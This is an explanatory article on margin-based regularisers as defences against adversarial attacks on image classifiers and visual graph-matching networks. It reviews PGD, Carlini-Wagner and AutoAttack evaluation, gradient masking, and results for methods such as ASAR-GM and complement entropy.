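# Margin-based regularisers that penalise wrong matches as a defence against adversarial attacks

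## Margins, wrong matches and how a defence is attacked

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In a common example, the attacker adds faint noise to a photograph of a cat, and an image classifier labels it a truck even though people still see a cat. Researchers described the effect more than a decade ago, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still call it a major failure mode of machine learning.

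Many models answer by picking from a set of candidates. The candidates might be classes such as cat and truck, keypoints (marked points) in a second image, faces in a database, or captions for a picture. The candidate the model picks is its *match*. One family of defences adds a term to the training loss that pushes the right candidate's score away from the scores of the wrong candidates the model is most likely to confuse with it. A term that favours models with some chosen property is called a regulariser, and one that acts on the gap between right and wrong answers is a margin-based regulariser. Designers hope that a wider gap will make the model harder to attack. Whether it appears to do so depends a good deal on which gap is meant and on how hard people have tried to break the trained model.

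### Three margins

A classifier first computes a raw score for each candidate i, the logit z_i. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the right answer and the logarithm is natural. Write *strongest rival* for the wrong candidate with the highest score. Three different quantities then go by the name of margin:

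- The logit margin is z_y minus the logit of the strongest rival.
- The probability margin is p_y minus the probability of the strongest rival.
- The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the model's answer.

The logit margin and the probability margin are both computed from the model's output on a single input, and both are positive exactly when the model's answer is right, but they are not interchangeable. The logit margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right answer and the most likely wrong one. It has no upper limit, while the probability margin cannot exceed one. If a model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first is right, its probability margin is 0.1 and its logit margin is 0.22. A model that gives 0.2 to the right answer and 0.1 to each of eight others has the same probability margin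 but a logit margin of 0.69.

The input margin is a distance in input space, and it cannot be determined from the model's output at a single point. For example, multiplying every logit by ten makes the logit margin ten times larger but changes no predictions, so every input margin stays the same. Attackers care about the input margin, but most regularisers act on one of the other two margins.

Most of this literature measures the size of a change with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest ℓ∞ norm the attacker is allowed. The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 held back for testing. The customary budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker shift each of an image's 3,072 colour values by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy at that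 budget is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change, or equivalently the share with an input margin above 8/255.

### What cross-entropy leaves open

Cross-entropy already pushes down every wrong answer, so it is not obvious what an extra term would add. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) write cross-entropy in terms of logits as log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_y. Its derivative with respect to a wrong logit z_k is p_k, the probability of that wrong answer, and its derivative with respect to the right logit is p_y − 1. A step of gradient descent on the logits therefore lowers each wrong logit in proportion to its probability, and lowers the strongest rival most.

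For the same three candidates, again with the right answer first, a model could output (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which splits the remaining 0.5 unevenly between the wrong answers, or (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which splits it evenly.

| | Lopsided (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | Even (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, −log p_y | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Probability margin | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| Logit margin | 0.223 | 0.693 |
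| Penalty, −log(1 − strongest rival's probability) | 0.511 | 0.288 |
| Entropy over the wrong answers | 0.500 | 0.693 |

The entropy in the last row measures how evenly probability is spread across the wrong answers. It equals −Σ q log q, where the q values are the wrong answers' probabilities rescaled to sum to one (0.8 and 0.2 for the lopsided output).

Cross-entropy has the same value for both outputs because it depends only on the probability of the right answer, whereas the penalty and the entropy differ between the two. For the lopsided output, cross-entropy alone gives a gradient of 0.4 on the strongest rival and 0.1 on the third candidate. Adding the penalty at equal weight doubles the first to 0.8 and cuts the second to 0.033. It also increases the size of the gradient on the right answer from 0.5 to 0.833.

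How a model divides probability among the wrong answers hardly matters when the model is very confident. If the right answer has a probability of 0.99, the most likely wrong answer has at most 0.01, and the penalty is at most about 0.01 as well. But robust models are seldom that confident. Salvatore and colleagues put the typical confidence of robust networks at 60% to 70% on the CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, against 95% or more for many standard networks. That leaves 30% to 40% of the probability for the wrong answers, enough for its division among them to matter.

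Designers have made that choice in three ways. Some suppress the highest-scoring wrong answer with a penalty like the one in the table. Others spread the leftover probability evenly over all the wrong answers by rewarding entropy among them. Others choose confusable pairs, such as two keypoints that look alike, and separate those.

With three candidates and a fixed probability for the right answer, suppressing the strongest rival and spreading the remaining probability evenly always favour the same output. With four candidates, they can favour different outputs. The output (0.5, 0.24, 0.24, 0.02) has a lower penalty than (0.5, 0.26, 0.12, 0.12), 0.274 against 0.301, but it spreads the remainder less evenly, with an entropy over the wrong answers of 0.833 against 1.025. Separating chosen pairs can also change which output is better in the original example. If the third candidate is the look-alike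 that matters, the lopsided output is better because it gives the look-alike 0.1, while the even output gives it 0.25.

### Training on attacked inputs

All three designs change what the model should output for a given input. Adversarial training changes the inputs. At every step the trainer perturbs the training images so as to raise the model's loss and then updates the model on the results. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, state it as a min–max problem:

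min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, δ is the perturbation, L is the cross-entropy and E is the average over training pairs of an image x and its label y. The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. Adding a regulariser to this scheme involves two choices that are easy to overlook: whether to apply it to the clean images, the attacked ones or both, and whether the inner attack should raise it along with the cross-entropy or ignore it.

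Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, holding the model's weights fixed.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
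4. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, each round sets x_new = Proj(x_old + α · sign(∇L)). Although the method is called descent, the attacker climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative. Bartoldson and colleagues train with ten rounds and a step of 2/255, so four steps in the same direction use up the budget. They estimate that such a training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Researchers usually run more rounds when they test a model, and PGD-50, for example, means 50 rounds.

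### Better attacks than plain PGD

PGD attacks a model by increasing a loss, and cross-entropy can be a poor choice. If the correct class has a logit 20 higher than its only serious rival, the rival's probability is about two billionths, and the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is equally tiny. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient is enough, but the attack fails if the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

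In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner listed seven functions that an attacker might minimise. One takes the highest logit among the other classes, subtracts the logit of the class that the attacker wants, and replaces any negative result with zero. Another does the same with probabilities. The logit version became the default because, according to *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020), logits mostly vary linearly with the input, whereas losses computed after softmax can vary exponentially and vanish. A parameter κ sets how far ahead the attacker's class must be before the search stops. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that when κ is zero, the adversarial example barely crosses the decision boundary, and a slight further disturbance may undo the attack.

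An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can maximise the strongest rival's logit minus the right answer's logit, which is the negative of the logit margin. The gradient of this objective with respect to the logits is +1 for the rival and −1 for the right answer, however confident the model is. The defender tries to widen the same margin that the attacker tries to reduce, but the attacker has an advantage because the defender widens it at the training images, while the attacker can search anywhere within the budget around a new image.

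Carlini and Wagner's full attack also searches differently from PGD. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes it as maximising the loss minus λ times the size of the perturbation, with a binary search over λ to find the smallest change that succeeds. This is a direct attempt to measure the input margin, but it can give only an upper bound, because a successful perturbation proves that the margin is no larger than that perturbation, while a failed search proves nothing. Many papers use only the loss and run it inside PGD, so "a CW attack" in a results table may mean either the full attack or PGD with the CW loss.

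By 2020 every team was choosing its own attack, step size and number of rounds, which made defences hard to compare. Croce and Hein proposed a fixed test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It has four parts and nothing to tune:

- A version of PGD that needs no hand-set parameters climbs the cross-entropy.
- The same version of PGD climbs a margin loss, the difference of logits ratio, aiming in turn at nine wrong classes.
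- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries out changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and watches the scores.

*New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes the difference of logits ratio as the reversed logit margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so inflating them doesn't protect a model against attacks that use the ratio. An image counts as robust only if the model withstands all four attacks on it. This matters because two attacks with the same success rate often succeed on different images.

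Robust accuracy scores from PGD and AutoAttack are not comparable, because the gap between them varies. Bartoldson and colleagues expect accuracy under 40 steps of PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a gap of almost nine points for one training method, with 51.31% accuracy under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Both attacks give only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because each tries only some of the allowed perturbations and a stronger attack may find ones they missed.

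### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

The bound can be very loose when a defence causes gradient masking, which means it leaves the attacker without useful gradients even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six completely and one partially. Some of the defences had non-differentiable steps, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient exploded or vanished.

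For example, the k-winners-take-all activation function keeps the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input changes which values are kept, so the output jumps and the local gradient is of little use for predicting the new output. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, the defence has a robust accuracy of 18.50% under standard AutoAttack and 7.40% after the evaluators gave Square Attack thirty restarts.

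A margin-based regulariser can mask gradients unintentionally. If the term inflates the logits until softmax saturates, the cross-entropy gradient fades and plain PGD stalls, even though the input margin may not have changed. Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of masked gradients that a reader can look for in a results table: one-step attacks do better than iterative ones, attacks without gradient access do better than attacks with it, random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, a larger allowed perturbation does not raise the attacker's success rate, or attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some inputs.

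The stronger check is an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although the designers of nearly all of them had already run adaptive evaluations. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Because AutoAttack is automated, a poor score against it is strong evidence that a defence fails, but a good score still needs to be confirmed with an adaptive attack.

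Tramèr and colleagues also found that, in many cases, combining a new defence with adversarial training made the model less robust than adversarial training alone, although designers often present the combination as stronger than either part. A defence that weakens the attack used in training also weakens what the model learns from that attack. A good score for a regulariser combined with adversarial training is therefore little evidence that the regulariser helps, until somebody repeats the measurement without it.

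### The current yardstick on CIFAR-10

According to RobustBench, an ordinary undefended network correctly classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images but 0.0% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The best defended models now reach around 75% under attack.

MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack score on the RobustBench leaderboard, 75.28%. It is an operator that damps small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained model. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers the score to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it below the model it builds on, the largest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, which scores 73.71%.

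*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 defended models in this category of the leaderboard, none newer than 2024. Outside the leaderboard, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues), presented at a 2025 conference, reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reported 76.4% after adding a distance-based classifier to an existing robust model, but Wang used a different attack procedure, so this figure is not directly comparable with the AutoAttack result.

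Robust accuracy probably has a ceiling below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from models of many sizes and predicted that it would level off near 90%. They also ran a small study in which people scored around 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer fitted their original labels. Bunzel found that defended models were also less accurate on clean images, by an average of 7.59 points, than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

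75% is too harsh a standard for a loss function from 2019 or 2021. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images, and Wu and colleagues used 50 million. The best RobustBench entry without extra or synthetic images scores 58.09%, and the 2018 model that established PGD-based adversarial training scores 44.04%. A regulariser tested with only the original 50,000 training images should be judged against those two scores.

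## Keeping look-alike keypoints apart in graph matching

In visual graph matching, a model receives two pictures of similar objects, each with a set of keypoints, and has to pair the keypoints that mark the same part, such as the left ears of two cats. The candidates change with every input, whereas a classifier chooses among the same classes for every image. The most likely wrong match is often on the same object as the correct one. For example, a keypoint on one leg of a four-legged dining table has three near-copies a short distance away.

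### From two images to a matrix of matches

Most recent systems follow roughly the same sequence:

1. A convolutional network processes both images, and the system reads off a feature vector at each keypoint.
2. Delaunay triangulation joins the keypoints of each image into a graph. It draws triangles between the points so that no point lies inside the circle through the corners of any triangle.
3. A graph neural network updates each keypoint's vector using the vectors of its neighbours.
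4. The system compares every keypoint in the first image with every keypoint in the second and stores the results in a similarity matrix, S.
5. Sinkhorn normalisation rescales the rows and columns in turn until each sums to one. Entry X_ij of the resulting matrix serves as the probability that keypoint i matches keypoint j.
6. At test time, the Hungarian algorithm converts the probabilities into a one-to-one assignment.

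Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Matching with Bi-level Noisy Correspondence*, write the goal as finding the matrix Y that maximises

tr(Yᵀ F_A Y F_B) + tr(Sᵀ Y)

Y has a row for each keypoint in image A and a column for each keypoint in image B, with a 1 where two keypoints match and a 0 elsewhere. The second term adds up the similarities of the matched keypoints. F_A and F_B hold the similarities between keypoints within each image, so the first term rewards matching closely related keypoints in A to closely related keypoints in B. The first term makes the problem NP-hard, so practical systems approximate the solution.

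If the first term is left out, Lin and colleagues can express training as a contest between whole matchings, with the loss

L = max_Y tr(S Yᵀ) − tr(S Y*ᵀ)

where Y* is the right matching. The loss is the total similarity of the best-scoring matching minus that of the right one, and it is zero when the right matching wins. This is close to a negative logit margin, except that the strongest rival is now an entire matching.

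Under the one-to-one rule, an error at one keypoint can cause an error at another, which does not happen in ordinary classification. Suppose keypoint a₁ has similarity 0.90 to its true partner b₁ and 0.85 to b₂, while a₂ has similarity 0.70 to its true partner b₂ and 0.80 to b₁. On its own, a₁ would be matched correctly. But the correct matching has a total similarity of 1.60 and the swapped one 1.65, so the swap is chosen and both keypoints are mismatched. A defence can therefore widen the margin at one keypoint and still leave it mismatched because of a look-alike elsewhere. If both images have the same number of keypoints and every keypoint must be matched, a matching can never contain exactly one error.

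### The False Matching Loss

The first loss to consider was designed without any attacker in view. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Graph Matching under Quadratic Constraint*, were worried about imbalance. Two images with ten keypoints each give a matrix with 10 right entries and 90 wrong ones. The usual training loss applies cross-entropy to each entry separately:

L_ce = −Σ [ X*_ij log X_ij + (1 − X*_ij) log(1 − X_ij) ]

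Here X* is the true matrix. Gao and colleagues objected that this loss ignores the imbalance, and also that it becomes infinite when the probability of a right match approaches zero. They saw the second problem in practice, as gradients that exploded during training. Their replacement, the False Matching Loss, is

L_fm = exp(α Σ X_ij (1 − X*_ij)) + exp(β Σ X*_ij (1 − X_ij))

with α = 2 and β = 0.1. The first sum is the probability assigned to wrong matches, and the second is the probability missing from right ones.

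These two sums are often equal. If every keypoint in the first image has a partner and every row of X sums to one, any probability missing from the right entries must be on the wrong ones. If this total is u, the loss becomes exp(2u) + exp(0.1u), which depends on how much probability is on wrong entries but not on which wrong entries it is on.

For a single keypoint with three candidates, the outputs (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both give a False Matching Loss of 3.77. The older entry-by-entry cross-entropy gives 1.309 and 1.269, so it is lower for the second output, whose strongest wrong candidate is less likely. The False Matching Loss therefore does not single out the most likely wrong match, although the normalisation step still passes more of the gradient to more likely wrong matches, as it does with ordinary cross-entropy. Gao and colleagues plotted a three-candidate example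 and also found that the loss was flat between the two wrong answers. They considered this an advantage, arguing that every point between two wrong answers is still far from the truth.

The exponential makes training concentrate on the image pairs that the model gets badly wrong, because the loss is more than fifty times as steep for a pair with u = 3 as for a pair with u = 1.

Gao and colleagues tested the loss on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs in 20 object classes with 7,020 training images and 1,682 test images. Swapping the new loss into PCA-GM, an existing matching network, raised the share of correctly matched keypoints from 63.8% to 66.3%. An alternative improvement to cross-entropy reached 64.3%. Results improved for 15 classes and got worse for 5, including a drop of four percentage points for birds.

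They also ran a robustness test, but it provides little evidence about attacks, because it added stray keypoints at random positions at test time and measured the benefit of a separate structural constraint, not of the loss.

### Attacking pixels and keypoint positions

Early attacks on graph matching changed the graph's structure. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Graph Matching*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this to push the attacked nodes into dense regions, where they are hard to tell from their neighbours. *Integrated Defense for Resilient Graph Matching* proposes a defence against two other attacks on graph structure.

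Ren, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Appearance and Structure Aware Robust Deep Visual Graph Matching*, considered an attacker who works on the images and their keypoints. Their defence, ASAR-GM, is the main case of a regulariser for look-alike keypoints. The attacker has two tools:

- A pixel attack changes colour values by up to 8/255, the customary budget for image classifiers, in steps of 2/255.
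- A position attack moves keypoints by up to 8 pixels along each axis in an image 256 pixels wide, in steps of 2 pixels.

Moving a keypoint makes the network read the keypoint's features from the wrong spot, and may also cause the triangulation to join it to different neighbours. A combined attack changes both pixels and keypoint positions.

The supplement to *Appearance and Structure Aware Robust Deep Visual Graph Matching* (2022) contains results for NGMv2, a stronger matching network than PCA-GM. Undefended, NGMv2 matches 80.4% of Pascal VOC keypoints correctly. A one-step attack on keypoint positions lowers this to 64.47%, a one-step attack on pixels to 36.97%, and the two combined to 33.51%. Moving keypoints therefore does less damage than changing pixels, at least for a single step on this network.

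To find which part of the network fails, Ren and colleagues then computed one similarity matrix from attacked inputs and the other from clean inputs. Under the one-step pixel attack, accuracy was 56.1% when only the keypoint similarities came from attacked inputs and 40.39% when only the edge similarities did. They suggest that corrupted edges do more harm because they affect the graph neural network more. This complicates the case for a defence based on look-alike keypoints, because confusion between individual keypoints is apparently the smaller weakness. The two weaknesses can't be fully separated, though, because such systems build their edge similarities from keypoint features.

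### How the appearance-aware regulariser joins adversarial training

ASAR-GM adds a term called the appearance-aware regulariser, which Ren and colleagues apply to keypoints that look alike across the two graphs and that the model is therefore likely to confuse. The selection goes by appearance within the pair of images at hand, so nobody has to draw up a list of confusable parts in advance. The term has a weight, β, of 1.5 for every training example. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the False Matching Loss.)

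Ren and colleagues add the regulariser to adversarial training and test three configurations. Two produce their training examples with a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and the third uses two steps of PGD. In the one-step versions, a single extra backward pass through the network is enough to both compute the regulariser and craft the attack. Ordinary adversarial training with n steps of PGD needs n extra passes, so the method takes little compute by comparison.

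The supplement compares ASAR-GM with pixel adversarial training, which trains the same network on pixel attacks. The table gives NGMv2's accuracy on Pascal VOC.

| Attack | Undefended | Pixel adversarial training | ASAR-GM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner (C&W) on pixels, 20 steps | 2.31% | 70.72% | 70.79% |
| PGD on pixels, 20 steps | 24.37% | 70.5% | 70.58% |
| PGD on pixels, 50 steps | 23.94% | 70.5% | 70.58% |
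| PGD on pixels and positions, 50 steps | 21.46% | 54.09% | 69.6% |
| Transferred from undefended NGMv2 | not applicable | 71.33% | 73.23% |

Against pixel attacks, ASAR-GM is ahead by less than a tenth of a point, which is too little to count as a difference. These measurements can vary by several points. For example, undefended PCA-GM scores 9.8% under 20-step pixel PGD in one of the supplement's tables and 14.04% in another.

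Under the combined attack, however, ASAR-GM leads by 15.51 points. The regulariser may not be the reason, because ASAR-GM was also trained on perturbed keypoint positions, which pixel adversarial training does not include. Ren and colleagues credit these perturbations, which they describe as a form of data augmentation, for ASAR-GM's better accuracy on clean images.

The size of each model's drop fits this explanation. Adding position changes to 50-step pixel PGD lowers the score of pixel adversarial training by 16.41 points and that of ASAR-GM by only 0.98. A regulariser that separates look-alikes might also help against displaced keypoints. A fair test would need a model trained on both attacks without the regulariser, which the supplement doesn't include.

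### The evidence from PCA-GM

The supplement's PCA-GM results come closer to isolating the causes because they include a model trained only on position attacks. All attacks in this table use 20 PGD steps.

| Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Position attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 64.78% | 14.04% | 31.47% | 12.56% |
| Pixel attacks (FGSM) | 54.45% | 54.15% | 36.73% | 36.48% |
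| Position attacks | 66.17% | 46.18% | 51.1% | 38.13% |
| Appearance-aware regulariser | 60.85% | 56.77% | 46.10% | 44.20% |

Training on position attacks raises accuracy under the pixel attack by 32 points, although the model never trained on a pixel attack. This is plausibly because moving a keypoint changes the features the network extracts there, much as altering the pixels would. Position training is also the only defence in the table that improves accuracy on clean images, and it does slightly better than pixel training under the combined attack. A large part of the protection against combined attacks is available without any regulariser.

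The last row is the best evidence for the regulariser. It beats pixel training by 2.62 points under the pixel attack, 7.72 under the combined attack and 6.40 on clean images. Position training can't easily explain the gain under the pixel attack, because on its own it scores well below pixel training there.

If the regulariser was the only change from pixel training, it accounts for all three gains. Ren and colleagues' supplement suggests that it was, because it compares that row with pixel training. If the model in that row also trained on position attacks, that training may have contributed to the gains. Under position attacks, the model scores five points lower than one trained on them, which is weak evidence that the regulariser was the only change.

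Ren and colleagues report that the first of the three ASAR-GM configurations on NGMv2 reaches 81.14% on clean images, slightly above the undefended model's 80.4%, and 67.42% under a one-step combined attack. Yet the ASAR-GM model in the NGMv2 table scores 69.6% under a 50-step combined attack, which should be harder to withstand. The table most likely shows a different configuration, perhaps the one trained with two-step PGD. In that case, the improvement on clean images and the best robust accuracy belong to different models. If it is the same model, the one-step attack lowered accuracy more than the 50-step attack did, which is a standard symptom of gradient masking.

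Ren and colleagues tested whether random changes during training would improve accuracy on clean images as much as adversarial ones. Random changes to keypoint locations lowered NGMv2's clean accuracy to 70.91%. Changing the graph structure at random gave 79.02%, and changing both gave 80.43%. They concluded that random noise harms generalisation, but 80.43% is practically the same as the undefended model's accuracy. The adversarial version scored about 0.7 points higher than both the undefended model and the model trained with both random changes.

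### How strong were the attacks?

One weakness of the evaluation is that the supplement's combined attacks used either PGD or FGSM, but never C&W, which was much stronger against the undefended NGMv2 network. With 20 steps each, PGD on the pixels left the network with 24.37% accuracy, while C&W left it with 2.31%.

An attacker who can change both pixels and positions can choose to change only the pixels, which reduces the accuracy of undefended NGMv2 to 2.31%. Its true accuracy under a combined attack therefore can't exceed 2.31%, but its measured accuracy under the combined PGD attack was 21.46%, which is at least 19 points too high.

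The defended models don't show the same gap. Under pixel attacks, both score about 0.2 points higher against C&W than against PGD, so changing the loss makes little difference. This is some reason to think that a combined C&W attack wouldn't cause ASAR-GM to collapse, but the evidence is indirect because position attacks may behave differently. The 69.6% under combined PGD is the result that most needs a stronger test.

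Ren and colleagues give two arguments that their model is robust and doesn't merely hide its gradients. One is that accuracy stops falling as the attack takes more steps. ASAR-GM scores 70.58% after both 20 and 50 steps of PGD. But accuracy can level off either because the attack has found the worst input or because it is stuck. The undefended model's accuracy also barely changes, from 24.37% to 23.94%, even though an attack using a different loss would have brought it close to zero.

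The other argument rests on a transfer attack. Ren and colleagues crafted adversarial inputs on the undefended NGMv2 network and then gave them to the defended models. They used MI-FGSM, an iterative attack that carries momentum from one step to the next. A transfer attack needs no gradients from the model it targets, so gradient masking there can't obstruct it. ASAR-GM scored 73.23%, higher than when PGD attacked it directly.

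This rules out one warning sign, since an attack without access to the model's gradients did not outperform an attack with access. But an undefended network is a poor stand-in for an adversarially trained one, because the two are likely to rely on different features. Transferring attacks from the pixel-trained NGMv2 model would have been a harder test, as would Square Attack, which needs no stand-in model.

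The protection is also uneven across the supplement's visual examples. Ren and colleagues sampled one image pair from each of ten classes, with 79 keypoints in all. The undefended model matched 71 correctly on clean images and 13 under the combined attack, and the defended model matched 63 under attack. The defended model matched all nine keypoints on a sheep under attack, where the undefended model matched none. On a person, it matched only 4 of 14 under attack, compared with 12 for the undefended model on the clean pair.

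### Later work on robust matching

Nobody seems to have published an attack designed specifically against ASAR-GM. *Supplementary Material for Graph Matching with Bi-level Noisy Correspondence* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares ASAR-GM with the paper's own method, but only on ordinary image pairs, without attacks. Lin and colleagues were studying annotation errors, in which people put keypoints slightly off target or on the wrong part, especially when something blocks the view. The model then learns false matches from the resulting labels. These errors displace keypoints, as position attacks do, but annotators aren't looking for the displacement that does the most damage.

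A separate line of work tries to prove that no attack within a certain distance can succeed. Randomised smoothing is a common way to do this for classifiers. It runs the model on many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added, takes a majority vote over the answers, and uses the size of the majority to calculate a distance within which the vote can't change. This is harder for matching because there are so many possible answers. Ten keypoints in each image allow 3,628,800 one-to-one matchings, so each noisy copy may produce a slightly different matching, and it may be that none wins a majority.

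Shao and colleagues adapted randomised smoothing to visual graph matching in a KDD 2024 paper. They group similar matchings together, which makes a majority easier to reach, and draw the noise from distributions that reflect the relations between keypoints. A stronger attack could lower the 69.6% for ASAR-GM, but it can't break the guarantee that smoothing provides. That guarantee applies only to the smoothed model and the type of perturbation covered by the proof, so it can't be compared directly with accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

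### Choosing confusable pairs with a pilot network

Selecting rivals by appearance assumes that a model will confuse the candidates that look alike. A trainer can also observe which candidates a model confuses, as Nouri (2026) did for a classifier of handwritten letters in *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition*.

Nouri first trained a pilot network for five epochs, then counted its errors on 6,240 images held out from that training. The eight most confused pairs became the targets, led by I/L with 104 errors and G/Q with 38. The final network then trained with an extra term for these pairs only. It compares an image's feature vector z with the classifier's weight vectors for the right letter y and its rival j, and asks that

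cos(z, w_y) − cos(z, w_j) ≥ 0.10 + 0.10 A_yj

A_yj is 1 for the most confused pair and smaller for the others in proportion to their error rates. Any shortfall in the required margin adds to the loss, multiplied by A_yj and by an overall weight of 0.2. I/L, the most confused pair, therefore has the widest required margin and the heaviest penalty.

Nouri ran the controlled comparison that the ASAR-GM supplement lacks, training a second network with the same architecture, images, image order and settings but without the extra term. The regularised network scored 95.67% on the test set and the plain one 95.63%, a difference of eight images out of 20,800. The regularised network got 124 images right that the plain one got wrong, but made 116 new errors.

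Training reduced the share of margin requirements that the network violated from about 23% to 9%. But errors within the eight target pairs fell only from 614 to 605. I/L had ten fewer errors and G/Q had eight more. Nouri suggests that G and Q differ in a small local detail, such as a tail, which a constraint on the feature vector of the whole image may not bring out. The experiment used one random seed and a baseline that was already strong, so it can't exclude a small benefit.

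Nouri also tested both networks on rotated, shifted, noisy and blurred letters and on thickened and thinned strokes. None of the ten differences was statistically significant, and the tests did not include an adversarial attack.

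## Spreading probability evenly over the wrong classes

Nouri needed a pilot network to find out which letters a model confuses. Two methods from 2019 avoid this step by treating every wrong class alike. They reward a model for spreading the probability it doesn't assign to the correct class evenly over the wrong ones.

### Complement objective training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Complement Objective Training*, objected that cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the right class and largely ignores the others. They added the entropy over the wrong answers as a second objective and called it complement entropy. For one image it is

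H(q) = −Σ_{j≠y} q_j log q_j, where q_j = p_j / (1 − p_y)

With K classes, the entropy reaches its maximum of log(K − 1) when every wrong class has the same probability, (1 − p_y)/(K − 1).

Each training step updates the weights twice. The first lowers the cross-entropy, and the second raises the complement entropy. Chen and colleagues divide the complement entropy by K − 1 to keep the two objectives on a similar scale. The extra pass through the network makes training about 1.6 times longer.

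The two updates partly conflict. For the output (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), with the right class first, cross-entropy pushes down both wrong logits, with gradients of 0.4 and 0.1. Complement entropy (before the division) pushes the stronger wrong logit down and the weaker one up, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.222.

The method slightly improves accuracy on ordinary images. A ResNet-110 misclassified 7.56% of CIFAR-10 test images after normal training and an average of 6.99% (standard deviation 0.12 points) over five runs with the second objective. Four other networks also improved, two of them by less than 0.1 points.

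### The flat valley and the guiding factor

Complement entropy can't train a classifier alone, because it doesn't depend on the logit of the right class. If the first of three classes is right, the outputs (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) have the same complement entropy, although the second output is a misclassification. The loss is lowest whenever the two wrong classes have equal probabilities. Once training reaches that point, the gradient is zero, so the loss does nothing to raise the probability of the right class.

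Several of the same researchers proposed a replacement later that year. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, suspected that the gradients of the two objectives were competing, and merged both aims into one loss. Guided complement entropy, or GCE, is

L_GCE = −p_y^α · H(q) / log(K − 1)

averaged over the batch. The division by log(K − 1) keeps the loss between −1 and 0 for any number of classes. (The published equation has one minus sign too many for that range. Read literally, it would reward uneven rivals.)

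The guiding factor p_y^α makes the loss keep falling as the right class gains probability, even when the wrong classes already share the rest evenly. The exponent α controls how the loss falls, as some three-class outputs show. Training lowers this loss, guided complement entropy (GCE), and raises complement entropy.

| Output, right class first | Complement entropy | GCE, α = 1 | GCE, α = 1/3 | GCE, α = 1/10 |
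|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.693 | −0.900 | −0.965 | −0.990 |
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.693 | −0.500 | −0.794 | −0.933 |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.693 | −0.200 | −0.585 | −0.851 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.500 | −0.361 | −0.573 | −0.674 |

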